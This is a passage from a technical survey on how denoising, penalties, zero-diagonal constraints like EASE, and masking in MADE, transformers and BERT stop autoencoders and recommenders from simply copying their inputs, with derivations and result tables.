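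Denoising also made the features more useful for classification. Vincent and colleagues pretrained networks with three hidden layers on ten classification problems, choosing the noise level on validation data. Pretraining with denoising autoencoders gave a lower error than pretraining with ordinary autoencoders on nine of the ten. On rotated digits with photographs in the background, the error fell from 51.93% to 43.76%. On standard MNIST digits it fell only from 1.40% to 1.28%, which is within the margin of error. These results are indirect evidence about copying, because an ordinary autoencoder can learn features that are poor for classification without copying its input exactly.

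### Penalties on derivatives

Noise works by making the output suffer from changes in the input, so a designer can also penalise that sensitivity directly. In 2011, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, proposed the contractive autoencoder, which adds to the reconstruction loss

λ·Σ(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)²,

the sum of the squared derivatives of every hidden unit with respect to every input. For a sigmoid unit, ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ equals hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)Wⱼᵢ. The network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the weights, or by pushing hidden units close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. For a linear hidden layer only the first option exists, and the penalty is ordinary weight decay.

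By itself, the penalty would make the hidden layer collapse to a constant, because a constant layer has derivatives of zero. The reconstruction loss prevents this by requiring the hidden layer to retain information about the input. The remaining features should respond to the ways real examples vary and not to other changes. In Rifai and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained with this penalty matched or beat those pretrained with denoising on a range of image classification problems.

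The relation between noise and derivative penalties comes from a Taylor expansion. Let r(x) be the reconstruction and add Gaussian noise ε with a small variance σ² to each input. The average of ‖r(x + ε) − x‖² is then approximately

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²·Σ(∂rₖ/∂xᵢ)²,

plus a term that becomes small as the reconstruction improves. In the two-weight example this is exactly the penalty νa². The expansion is exact for any linear network. For nonlinear ones it holds only when the noise is small, so it does not cover the heavy corruption that Vincent and colleagues used. This probably explains why they could not reproduce the effect of noise with weight decay.

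Noise penalises the derivatives of the final output, while the contractive penalty acts only on those of the hidden layer. Rifai and colleagues considered this an advantage, because only the hidden layer would be kept for classification. On its own, however, the contractive penalty does little to stop a single sigmoid unit from copying its input through a tiny incoming weight and a large outgoing one, as in the example with F2. With an incoming weight of 0.1, the unit's squared derivative is only about 0.0006, so the penalty is very small. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by tying the weights, so that each outgoing weight equals the corresponding incoming one. Tied weights are not needed with input noise, because a large outgoing weight magnifies the noise along with the signal.

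Both penalties apply to the derivatives that represent the intended task as well as the one that represents copying. Stein's risk estimate, a method from image denoising, penalizes only the copying derivative, that of each output with respect to its own input.

### Input dropout

Input dropout sets each input to zero with probability p during training. In the common "inverted" version, the surviving inputs are divided by 1 − p so that their average stays the same. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* works out what this does in linear regression. An input xᵢ with weight wᵢ now contributes random variation to the prediction, and averaging over the dropout and the data adds

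p/(1 − p)·Σwᵢ²(σᵢ² + μᵢ²)

to the squared error, where σᵢ² and μᵢ are the variance and mean of that input. This is weight decay with a separate strength for each input, set by the data.

In the two-weight example, with var(z) = 1 and all means at zero, applying dropout only to c at p = 0.5 is equivalent to ν = 1.25 and gives a = 0.17. If c is a temperature that averages 20°C, the same dropout rate gives a = 0.0006, because the squared mean adds 400 to the variance. How much the network copies therefore depends on the choice of units, and changing from Celsius to Kelvin would strengthen the penalty again. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* calls this dependence on the mean undesirable, and subtracting the mean beforehand removes it.

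If the designer replaces hidden values with the input's mean instead of zero and omits the rescaling, the penalty falls only on inputs whose contributions tend to cancel each other. As p approaches 1, each weight approaches the value it would have in a regression on that input alone. That value is 1 for an input that is also the target, so even very heavy masking would leave the copy in place.

The derivations apply to linear models. A version of the penalty based on average gradients also fell as dropout increased in networks with up to ten hidden layers, trained on data about credit, income and telephone customers. Predictive performance mostly got worse as well. These networks predicted a separate target rather than their own inputs, so the experiments confirm how dropout changes the weights but do not measure its effect on copying.

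### Ladder networks keep the path open

Like the modified masked autoencoder in the previous section, ladder networks give fine detail a separate route to the reconstruction, so the top layers do not have to carry it. They also add noise to that route. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues, 2015) uses the reconstruction as an auxiliary output that lets a classifier learn from unlabelled images.

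The classifier processes each image twice, once clean and once with noise added to the input and every layer. A decoder then works from the top layer down. At each layer, it estimates each unit's clean activation from a signal from the layer above and the unit's noisy activation, which reaches the decoder through a lateral connection. Training minimises the classification loss plus a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors.

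For one unit whose clean value has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ_z², the best estimate from a noisy value z̃ is

ẑ = v·z̃ + (1 − v)·μ, with v = σ_z²/(σ_z² + σ_n²),

where σ_n² is the noise variance. This is the two-weight formula again, with μ as the prediction from elsewhere and v as the copying weight. In the ladder network, the signal from above determines both μ and v through small learned functions, so a unit can copy more when the layers above know less about it. Without noise, v would be 1. Rasmus and colleagues say in a footnote that the point of the noise is to stop the lateral connections from "short-circuiting the decoder".

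They also found that some noise encourages copying. Each layer used batch normalisation, which rescales activations by the mean and spread of the current batch. These statistics vary from batch to batch, which added shared noise to the noisy activations and the clean targets. A decoder can reproduce this shared noise only by copying it. In the two-weight example, shared noise m changes the target to c + m and the input to c + m + n, so the variance of m adds to s². If that variance is 0.25, the best a for ν = 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Rasmus and colleagues corrected for this by using the activations before normalisation as targets and rescaling the error to match.

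With labels for only 100 of the MNIST digits, the ladder network reached a test error of 1.06%, compared with 21.74% for the same classifier with noise but no decoder. With all the labels, the errors were 0.57% and 0.80%. Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, then removed the parts one at a time and tuned each version separately:

| Network | Test error, 100 labels | Test error, 60,000 labels |
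|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 25.80% | 1.18% |
| Classifier with noise | 23.03% | 0.82% |
| Noise and reconstruction at the input only, no lateral connections | 16.39% | 0.82% |
| The same with lateral connections | 1.86% | 0.73% |
| Full ladder network | 1.09% | 0.61% |

With few labels, opening the lateral connections had by far the largest effect. Blocking them completely raised the error from 1.86% to 16.39%. With all the labels, they mattered much less. In that setting, tuning the version without them set the reconstruction loss weight to zero, leaving only a classifier with noise.

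Other variants help explain why the open path did no harm. When the decoder simply added the two signals with fixed weights, the error with 100 labels rose to 5.03%, so it seems important that the layers above can adjust how much each unit copies. The original design starts training with the lateral weights at 1 and the weights from above at 0, which is close to a copy. Reversing this raised the error slightly, to 1.31%. Starting near a copy is therefore not a problem if the loss pushes the network away from it. Pezeshki and colleagues did not test lateral connections without any noise, so their results do not show how much copying the noise prevented.

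### Choosing the noise level and the penalty weight

Noise and penalties are easy to add to an existing design. The classifier in a ladder network can be any standard feedforward network, and it works without the decoder after training. But training takes about three times the computation per step. Input noise and dropout need only a change to the training data. The designer can raise or lower the strength of the noise or penalty until the network keeps as much of the input as it needs.

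But the reconstruction error on clean inputs can't guide this choice, because it is lowest when there is no noise and the network copies its input perfectly. The designer needs a separate measure, such as accuracy on the main task. Rasmus and colleagues chose their settings with 10,000 labelled validation images, even when the network trained on only 100 labels. They acknowledged that this would be impossible in a real case with so few labels.

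The noise level does not always have to be set precisely. In 2010, Vincent and colleagues found that masking beat no masking over a fairly wide range of levels on the hardest of their ten problems, whatever the number of hidden layers. In the ladder networks, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 mostly worked well, but 0.2 was better with 1,000 labels.

The weights on the reconstruction loss varied far more. The best ladder network for 100 labels used 1,000 for the input, 10 for the first hidden layer and 0.1 for every layer above. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* describes an earlier version with noise only at the input and a single reconstruction weight. The best value tested, 500, lowered the error with all labels from 0.89% to 0.68%. These weights depend on the scale of each loss term, so they are a poor guide for a different network.

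Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, asked whether the noise should change during training. They studied a denoising autoencoder with a direct connection of adjustable weight b from each noisy input to its own output. The input is √(1 − Δ) times the clean value plus √Δ times standard Gaussian noise. When the data form clusters with variance σ² around their centres, the best weight in high dimensions is

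b* = √(1 − Δ)·σ²/((1 − Δ)σ² + Δ).

Multiplying b* by √(1 − Δ) gives the weight on the clean value, σ²/(σ² + Δ/(1 − Δ)). This matches the two-weight formula with ν = Δ/(1 − Δ). With σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.25, the weight is about 0.03, so the network should copy very little and rely on the cluster centres it has learned.

They then calculated the noise schedule that gives the lowest final error at a fixed test noise. In the theoretical model, the reduction in error was about 10 to 30% larger than with constant noise, partly because the network learned the centres better and partly because b reached its best value sooner. On images of the digits 0 and 1, the error was up to 40% lower. In the theoretical model, the noise usually fell at first and rose moderately near the end, but for the digits it rose first and then fell, so a schedule that works for one dataset may be wrong for another. These schedules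 were designed to remove noise as accurately as possible, and some copying helps with that, so they are not the best schedules for minimising copying.

These methods work only if training can change the copying weight. Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, analysed a linear denoising autoencoder whose direct connection has a fixed weight of 1. Its output is (W₂W₁ + I)(x + noise), where the hidden layer between W₁ and W₂ has k units. To recover x, the trainable part has to output minus the noise. The direct connection made the test error less erratic when the number of input values, d, was only slightly larger than the number of training examples. But k hidden units can change the output in at most k directions. At least d − k independent directions therefore pass through unchanged, noise included, and neither more noise nor a stronger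 penalty can stop the network from copying them.

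## How do penalties and a forbidden connection compare when the answer can be computed exactly?

Both methods can be solved exactly for a linear autoencoder that recommends items. Suppose a streaming service keeps a table X with one row per user and one column per item, where an entry is 1 if the user has chosen the item and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder predicts each column from all the columns. Its weights form a matrix B, where Bᵢⱼ is the weight from item i to item j, and a user's score for item j is the sum of Bᵢⱼ over the items i in that user's history. The service recommends the highest-scoring items that the user has not chosen.

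The model is trained to reproduce X, which it can do perfectly with B = I. That solution is useless for recommendation because it gives every item outside the user's history a score of zero. Even so, well-tuned linear models of this kind compete with deep networks. In *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count EASE and EDLAE, both discussed below, among the recent leaders.

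### Two solutions from one matrix

The penalised model minimises ‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖², the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Let G = XᵀX, so that Gᵢⱼ is the number of users who chose both i and j, and Gⱼⱼ the number who chose j. Setting the derivative to zero gives (G + λI)B = G. With P = (G + λI)⁻¹, the solution is

B = PG = P(P⁻¹ − λI) = I − λP.

The weight from item j to itself is the copying weight, aⱼ = 1 − λPⱼⱼ. It is positive for every finite λ if at least one user chose the item.

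The model EASE adds a zero-diagonal constraint, Bⱼⱼ = 0 for every item. Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, took the constraint from an older model called SLIM and found an exact solution for it. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a term 2γⱼBⱼⱼ to the loss for each item and then chooses γⱼ so that the constraint holds. The derivative is now zero when

B = I − P·diag(λ + γ),

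and the diagonal of B is zero only if Pⱼⱼ(λ + γⱼ) = 1. The weights between different items are therefore

Bᵢⱼ = −Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼⱼ.

Both solutions invert the same matrix, so removing the connections takes no extra computation.

Take two items, each chosen by ten users, with six users choosing both. Then G = [[10, 6], [6, 10]], and the two models have these weights:

| λ | Penalised: item to itself | Penalised: from the other item | EASE: item to itself | EASE: from the other item |
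|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.306 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.055 |

In the penalised model, raising λ has two opposing effects on the weight from the other item. It reduces copying, which leaves more for the other item to explain, but it also shrinks that weight directly. The weight peaks at 0.167, where the copying weight is still 0.5. In EASE, λ only guards against overfitting. With no penalty, EASE gives the best linear prediction of each item from the others, which Steck notes is the exact conditional average for Gaussian data with zero mean.

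### What the copy does to the other weights

Dividing one solution by the other gives a simple rule. Since λPⱼⱼ = 1 − aⱼ, at the same λ

penalised weight from i to j = (1 − aⱼ) × EASE weight from i to j.

In the second row of the table, for example, 0.111 = (1 − 0.778) × 0.5. The penalised prediction is a mixture of the item's own value, with weight aⱼ, and the EASE prediction, with weight 1 − aⱼ. The mixture in the noise example of the previous section had the same form, and so does the formula for the copying weight:

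aⱼ = rⱼ/(rⱼ + λ),

where rⱼ is the lowest loss, penalty included, at which the other items can predict item j. In the two-item example with λ = 2, rⱼ is 7 and aⱼ is 7/9.

The copying weight has no direct effect on a recommendation, because it multiplies the item's own entry, which is zero for any item the user has not chosen. It affects recommendations only through the factor 1 − aⱼ. Within one item's score, this factor leaves the relative importance of the other items unchanged, but it differs between items, and a recommender compares scores across items. The factor is usually smallest for popular items, since they have more entries to explain and so a larger rⱼ.

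Suppose λ = 20, a popular film has rⱼ = 80 and an obscure one has rⱼ = 5. Their copying weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If EASE scores them 0.40 and 0.15 for some user, the penalised model scores them 0.08 and 0.12, so it recommends the obscure film first. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wants to watch, which can't be derived from the algebra. In the experiments below, the results vary with the data.

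### EASE on films and songs

Steck tested EASE on three public datasets: MovieLens 20M (136,677 users' ratings of 20,108 films), the Netflix Prize data and the Million Song Data. The model takes most of a new user's history as input and has to rank the items that were held back. The score, NDCG@100, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the held-back items appear nearer the top of a list of 100. Moon, Kim and Lee later ran the penalised model without the constraint on the same data in *It's Enough* (2023), tuning λ separately for each model.

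| Model | MovieLens | Netflix | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.191 | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| Penalised model | 0.407 | 0.380 | 0.345 |
| SLIM | 0.401 | 0.379 | too slow to finish |
| Best deep network in Steck's comparison | 0.426 | 0.386 | 0.316 |
| EASE | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.389 |

The constraint improved the score by about 3% on MovieLens, 4% on Netflix and 13% on songs. Steck considered it the model's most important property for accuracy. But it does not explain why EASE outperformed SLIM, because SLIM also has a zero diagonal. SLIM forbids negative weights, whereas about 60% of the weights in EASE were negative. When Steck set those to zero, accuracy fell to roughly SLIM's level.

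The best λ for the penalised model was 12.5 times the best λ for EASE on MovieLens and 40 times on the other two collections. A penalty that strong is needed to reduce copying, but it also discards much of the information about less popular items. As λ grows, B approaches G/λ, where G is a table of how often users chose two items together, and popular items dominate that table.

### Ordinary and emphasised denoising

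Dropping inputs at random should force a network to predict the missing items from the rest, and so prevent copying. Steck's *Autoencoders that don’t overfit towards the Identity* (2020) shows that for a linear autoencoder this is only partly true. Dropout limits copying only as much as the penalty it amounts to, described in the previous section. For dropout probability p and a table of zeros and ones, the strength of that penalty for each item is

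Λⱼ = p/(1 − p)·Gⱼⱼ.

Replacing λ with Λⱼ in the formula for the penalised model gives the exact result. In the two-item example, dropping a sixth of the inputs is equivalent to setting λ = 2, which gives a copying weight of 0.778. Dropping two thirds is equivalent to λ = 20, and the copying weight is still 0.306.

Steck's remedy is to weight the errors on dropped and surviving values separately, as Vincent and colleagues had done under the name emphasis. The weights are a for dropped values and b for surviving ones. His main theorem turns this random procedure into a fixed formula. Let

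f = b/(ap + b(1 − p)) and g = √(ab)/(ap + b(1 − p)).

Training with emphasis then has the same solution as minimising

‖X − XB′‖² + ‖Λ^½B″‖²,

where B′ is B with every diagonal weight multiplied by f, and B″ is B with every diagonal weight multiplied by g. If a = b, both factors are 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary dropout. If b = 0, both are zero, so the diagonal weights drop out of the loss and each item has to be predicted from the others. Steck calls the resulting model, with its diagonal set to zero, EDLAE. Its weights between items are those of EASE with Λ in place of λI.

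Solving this for the two items, with p = 1/6 and a = 1, shows what happens between the two extremes:

| b | Weight from the item to itself | Weight from the other item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary dropout) | 0.778 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 0.648 | 0.370 |
| 0.01 | 0.592 | 0.483 |
| 0 | undetermined | 0.5 |

As b falls, the weight from the other item rises to its value in EASE, but the item's weight to itself approaches 0.58 in this example, not zero. Steck argued that it would fall to zero because the penalty comes to dominate. But an item's weight to itself affects the loss only when its input survives, so b multiplies every term that contains this weight, including the penalty, and shrinking b leaves those terms in the same proportion. A separate, fixed penalty on all weights, which Steck used in his experiments, would push the item's weight to itself to zero as b shrinks.

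At b = 0 the loss does not depend on the diagonal. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss* that any diagonal is then equally good, and Steck's zero is one of infinitely many choices. Emphasis removes the damage that copying does to the other weights, but the output ignores its own input only if the designer sets the diagonal to zero. The choice of diagonal doesn't matter for a recommender, because it scores items that are missing from the input. In the thermometer example the reading is always present, so a leftover weight of 0.58 on it would hide more than half of any drift.

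Another approach removes the copy from the data. Steck (2019), in *Collaborative Filtering via High-Dimensional Regression*, split the training data so that each user's choice of an item appears in the input or the target, never both. The solution is I − P·diag(Gⱼⱼ + λ). For the two items with λ = 2, each item's weight from the other is 0.67 and its weight to itself is −0.33. The self-weight is negative because an item present in the input is always absent from the target, so the model still uses the item's own value, but with the opposite sign. In Steck's experiments, this version was somewhat less accurate than the zero-diagonal constraint but still competitive with several older models.

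### How much the constraint adds to a good penalty

Steck's 2020 experiments used smaller models, in which B is a product UVᵀ and U and V have only 1,000 columns each. Such a model can still copy its input in part, but not completely, because a matrix of rank 1,000 cannot equal the identity on some 20,000 items. On Netflix, models with an unrestricted diagonal began to fall behind at a rank of about 100, even with denoising. The diagonal is harder to control in these models, since changing one entry of U or V changes many entries of B. Steck showed that, for large enough ranks, emphasis is approximately equivalent to requiring each item's row in U to be at right angles to its row in V.

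The results, again as NDCG@100, put the constraint beside several kinds of penalty:

| Training method | MovieLens | Netflix | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on U and V separately | 0.376 | 0.357 | 0.249 |
| Equal penalty on all entries of UVᵀ | 0.407 | 0.369 | 0.266 |
| Penalty on UVᵀ that depends on the item | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.314 |
| Random dropout | 0.413 | 0.383 | 0.309 |
| Full emphasis (b = 0) | 0.420 | 0.394 | 0.320 |

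The scores in the third and fourth rows are close, as the theory predicts. Full emphasis scored best on all three collections, but it beat the item-specific penalty by only 0.003 to 0.010. The standard errors were 0.002 for MovieLens and 0.001 for the others, so the MovieLens difference is barely larger than the noise. Replacing weight decay with the item-specific penalty gained 0.027 to 0.065, so choosing the right penalty mattered more than removing the copy.

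Li and colleagues explain why weight decay does so badly. Penalising U and V separately is equivalent to penalising the singular values of the prediction, which can shrink the main patterns in the data but cannot change their directions. A zero diagonal does change the directions, though they describe the resulting improvement as slight, which fits Steck's figures.

### Is an identity map always a failure?

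Some reviewers of Steck's *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity* (2020) were not convinced that copying was a problem. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer pointed out that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly and still have a meaningful hidden layer. This reviewer guessed that Steck meant something narrower, a network that passes each feature through independently of the others. Another reviewer understood the value of avoiding the identity only after reading the technical sections, and asked for the reason to come much earlier. The conference's summary of the reviews also included a request for more intuition on this point.

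The published paper answers, in its introduction and a footnote, that the aim is still to minimise reconstruction error, but by predicting each feature from the others, because the model has to work on noisy or incomplete data. In the recommendation tests, the items to be predicted are never in the input, so a model that relies on copying loses accuracy. The second reviewer accepted this for recommendation but noted that not all autoencoding tasks have the same purpose.

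That qualification seems right. The first reviewer's case resembles *Self Identity Mapping*, where reconstruction serves a purpose, but EASE has no hidden layer, so copying the input produces nothing useful. Several reviewers also asked whether the results apply to nonlinear networks. The theorem covers only linear models, though Vincent and colleagues had found that emphasis improved denoising in nonlinear ones.

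### Relaxing the constraint

Moon and colleagues questioned whether the diagonal should be exactly zero. Their relaxed model lets each copying weight Bⱼⱼ rise as high as a limit ξ. Setting ξ = 0 gives EASE, and ξ = 1 gives the penalised model. For ξ between 0 and 1, the exact solution gives item j a copying weight of min(aⱼ, ξ) and multiplies its EASE weights from other items by 1 − min(aⱼ, ξ).

In the two-film example, a limit of 0.5 raises the popular film's score from 0.08 to 0.20 and leaves the other film's at 0.12, so the popular film comes first again. The limit controls how much the model can lower the scores of popular items.

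They compared the models on six collections, tuning λ and ξ on separate users. The "tail" columns count only the least popular 80% of items.

| Data | Penalised, all | EASE, all | Relaxed, all | Penalised, tail | EASE, tail | Relaxed, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.407 | 0.420 | 0.422 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Netflix | 0.380 | 0.394 | 0.395 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| Songs | 0.345 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.177 | 0.223 | 0.224 |
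| Gowalla (places visited) | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.111 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Amazon (books) | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.098 | 0.075 | 0.102 |

On Yelp and Amazon the penalised model did slightly better overall than EASE, and on Amazon's less popular books it did 31% better. The relaxed model matched or beat both everywhere. It was unlikely to do much worse, since it includes both as special cases and has an extra setting to tune. Over all items, its advantage over EASE ranged from zero on songs to just under 3% on Yelp and Amazon. On MovieLens it tripled the score for less popular films, but from a very low level.

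Moon and colleagues explain the pattern through principal components, the directions in which users' choices vary. The constraint subtracts most along directions with little variance, and on MovieLens these carry the relations between unpopular items. They conclude that the constraint suppresses these items' signals. The rule derived above suggests a slightly different description. At a fixed λ, the constraint divides every weight between two different items by 1 − aⱼ, which enlarges the weights towards popular items most. Unpopular items therefore fall in the ranking even though none of their weights shrink.

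Dropout narrows the gap between the constrained and unconstrained models. On songs, the constraint raised the score by 0.045 with the ordinary penalty but by only 0.004 with dropout. One likely reason is that the dropout penalty is proportional to an item's popularity, so the model no longer copies popular items more just because they have more entries. With dropout, the constraint still helped on Netflix and songs, made no real difference on MovieLens and hurt on the other three datasets.

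Moon and colleagues attribute the difference between collections to how unevenly users' choices are spread over the items. When a few popular items dominate, the penalised model needs a very large λ, which the constraint avoids. When choices are spread more evenly, the best λ is similar for both models, and the constraint hurts more than it helps. The explanation fits MovieLens and Netflix, where the Gini index of item popularity is 0.90 and 0.86 (0 means perfect equality and values close to 1 mean extreme concentration). It fits less well for songs, where the constraint helped most but the index is 0.56, close to Yelp's 0.51.

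### A wider range of emphasis

Guo and colleagues propose another explanation, based on the ratio of items to users. The ratio is 0.15 or less on MovieLens, Netflix and songs, where the constraint helped when combined with dropout, or did no harm. It is between 1.2 and 1.7 on Gowalla, Yelp and Amazon, where the constraint hurt. With many items and few users, most pairs of items have few users in common, so the estimated relations between them are unreliable.

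They got this result by solving Steck's emphasis problem for every b above zero, including b > a, where errors on surviving inputs count more than errors on dropped ones. In this range each item needs its own matrix inverse, and computing each one separately would take a number of steps proportional to the fourth power of the number of items. The matrices differ in only one row and one column, so Guo and colleagues could update a single inverse instead, which reduced the number of steps to the third power, as for EASE.

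The best b was above zero on most of the collections they examined. It was below a on MovieLens, Netflix and songs, close to a on Amazon, and larger than a on Yelp. The learned diagonal weights were mostly between 0.01 and 0.10, with larger values on Yelp and Amazon. Without an additional penalty on all weights, the new solutions were no better than the older models.

With that penalty, the improvements were mostly small. On MovieLens, NDCG@20 was 0.3421 for EDLAE, 0.3426 for the new model with a free diagonal and 0.3429 with a zero diagonal. On Amazon the free diagonal was clearly better, at 0.0613 against 0.0567, but the simple penalised model with dropout reached 0.0610. Guo and colleagues also repeated the comparison on five random splits of six collections, using two measures of accuracy. The free diagonal was significantly better than the zero diagonal in six of the twelve tests. For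 recall on the song data, the zero diagonal scored higher.

Here too, the weights from other items are those of the zero-diagonal model multiplied by one factor per item. Putting more weight on surviving inputs, through a larger b, lowers that factor most for items that the rest of the data predict poorly. This may help on sparse data because it lowers the scores of recommendations that rest on weak evidence. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that stronger links from items to themselves stabilise training when links between items are unreliable. However, the model has an exact solution, so there is no unstable training process to correct, and an item's own weight cannot affect its score when the item is absent from the input. They acknowledge that their theory does not determine the best b, so the designer still has to find it by testing.

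In all these full-rank models, a non-zero diagonal improves recommendations only by changing how items rank against each other. Training the zero-diagonal model and then multiplying each item's scores by a factor can have the same effect, without letting any output depend on its own input. With the factor 1 − min(aⱼ, ξ), unchosen items get the same scores as in Moon and colleagues' relaxed model.

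Steck had tried a similar correction in the longer 2019 paper, dividing each item's scores by the square root of its popularity. For an imaginary user who had watched only *The Matrix*, the top recommendations then included three sequels instead of one. Moon and colleagues did not compare their relaxed model with a rescaled EASE, so their experiments do not show that allowing copies is better than blocking them and adjusting the scores.

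## How can every path from an input to its own output be removed from a deep network?

In EASE, a single weight connects each item to its own output, so setting that weight to zero prevents copying. A deep network has many paths from an input to its own output, and the designer has to remove all of them.

A network can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each input, hidden unit and output, and an arrow from each value to every value calculated directly from it. If no chain of arrows leads from input i to output i, output i cannot depend on input i, whatever the weights are. It can still depend on another input that is nearly identical. If there is a chain, the output may still be independent of the input because some weights are zero or cancel out, but only training keeps them that way.

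A hidden unit whose value depends on input i must not feed output i, either directly or through later units. The more inputs a unit combines, the fewer outputs it can feed, and a unit that combines every input cannot feed any. Most of the drawbacks of architectural blocking come from this rule.

### Counting paths with masks

A layer's mask can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. Multiplying the masks of successive layers gives the number of paths from every input to every output. If the diagonal of the product is zero, no input has a path to its own output, so the network cannot copy it there.

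Clearing the diagonal of each layer separately does not achieve this. With three units per layer, the mask is [[0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 1], [1, 1, 0]], and two such layers give

[[2, 1, 1], [1, 2, 1], [1, 1, 2]].

Each input now has two paths to its own output, one through each of the other two units, but only one path to each of the other outputs.

Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015), in *MADE*, found masks that do work. They wanted an autoencoder whose outputs could be multiplied together to give the probability of a whole example. An ordinary autoencoder can't provide this, because by copying it could assign a probability of 1 to every possible example. In their design, each output predicts its input from the earlier inputs only. With D inputs, each hidden unit gets a number m between 1 and D − 1, and two rules set the masks:

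1. A hidden unit with number m receives inputs 1 to m.
2. Output d receives only hidden units with numbers below d.

Take three inputs and three hidden units numbered 1, 2 and 2. The input mask is [[1, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0], [1, 1, 0]] and the output mask is [[0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0], [1, 1, 1]]. Their product, with the output mask on the left, is

[[0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0], [3, 2, 0]].

The third output has three paths from x₁, two from x₂ and none from x₃. A path from input d to output d would have to pass through a hidden unit whose number is both at least d and below d, which is impossible under any numbering. The rule extends to deeper networks if each hidden unit receives input only from units in the previous layer with the same or a lower number.

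Besides blocking the copy, these masks remove other inputs that could help with a prediction. Because of the zeros above the diagonal, the output for x₂ can't use x₃, and the first output receives no input at all. The order is arbitrary, so Germain and colleagues could draw a new one for each training step, but in any single pass each output still uses only the inputs that come before its own in the order. But one pass gives all D predictions, whereas previous deep models of this kind took about D times as long as an ordinary network.

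Left-to-right language models apply the same one-sided rule to text. Predicting a word from the words on both sides is harder to arrange, and transformers leak the word into its own prediction in three ways.

### Three leaks in a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector, called a state, for the token at each position. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each state. For each position, it compares the query with the keys of all positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. An attention mask sets chosen weights to zero. A diagonal mask sets each position's weight on itself to zero, which resembles the zero-diagonal constraint in EASE.

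Suppose the tokens are A, B and C, and the network has to output A at position 1. The mask limits attention at position 1 to averaging the values of B and C, but the residual connection then adds the old state of position 1, which is A. The mask doesn't affect that addition, so even a single layer leaks A.

Even without the residual connection, a token can still reach its own output through the query. *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out that a position that does not attend to itself still uses its own token to compute its query. This can be enough to copy the token perfectly. Let the query at position 1 be a number a that identifies its token A. Let position 2 have key 1 and value 1, and position 3 have key 0 and value 0, which the network can arrange from the positions alone. The weight on position 2 and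 the weighted average of the values then both equal eᵃ/(eᵃ + 1), or sigmoid(a), from which later layers can recover a. Computing the query from the position without the token removes this path.

With both of these leaks closed, one attention layer is safe, but two are not:

| | Position 1 depends on | Position 2 depends on | Position 3 depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C |
| After layer 1 | B, C | A, C | A, B |
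| After layer 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

A reaches positions 2 and 3 in the first layer and returns to position 1 in the second. If all the attention weights are equal, position 1 ends up with A/2 + B/4 + C/4, in proportion to the path counts of 2, 1 and 1 above. Training can make the copy complete by having position 2 attend only to position 1 in the first layer and position 1 attend only to position 2 in the second.

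### Hiding the word itself

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted a language model that uses the words on both sides in every layer. They noted that each word could then indirectly "see itself", which would make it trivial to predict. They therefore leave every path in place but change the input. They choose 15% of the tokens in each training text at random, replace most of these with a special mask token, and score the network only on the chosen positions.

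The mask token never occurs in ordinary text, so the network would face different inputs in use. To reduce this mismatch, Devlin and colleagues replace only 80% of the chosen tokens with it. Another 10% become random tokens and the last 10% stay as they are. At a chosen position that shows an ordinary token, the token is therefore equally likely to be the original or a random replacement. Let p be the probability that the surrounding words alone would give this token. If random replacements come evenly from the vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the token is the original at about

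p/(p + 1/30,000).

Even for a word with p = 0.001, this is 97%, so copying almost any word that fits lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues left some tokens unchanged to tie each state to the word actually present. When the network's features were used without further training to find names in text, F1 was 94.9 with this mixture and 94.0 when every chosen token was masked. But random replacements without unchanged tokens gave 94.6, so most of that gain did not depend on copying.

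With this method, BERT gets less training signal from each pass, since 85% of the tokens are not scored. Devlin and colleagues found that it converged slightly more slowly than a left-to-right model but was more accurate almost from the start. On questions about a passage of text, a bidirectional model reached an F1 score of 87.9, compared with 77.8 for a left-to-right model trained on the same data, so blocking one side of the context can lower the score by about 10 points.

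A second drawback of masking is that a program predicting each word from all the others has to mask one word at a time, so a sentence of n words takes n passes through the network.

### Two states for every token

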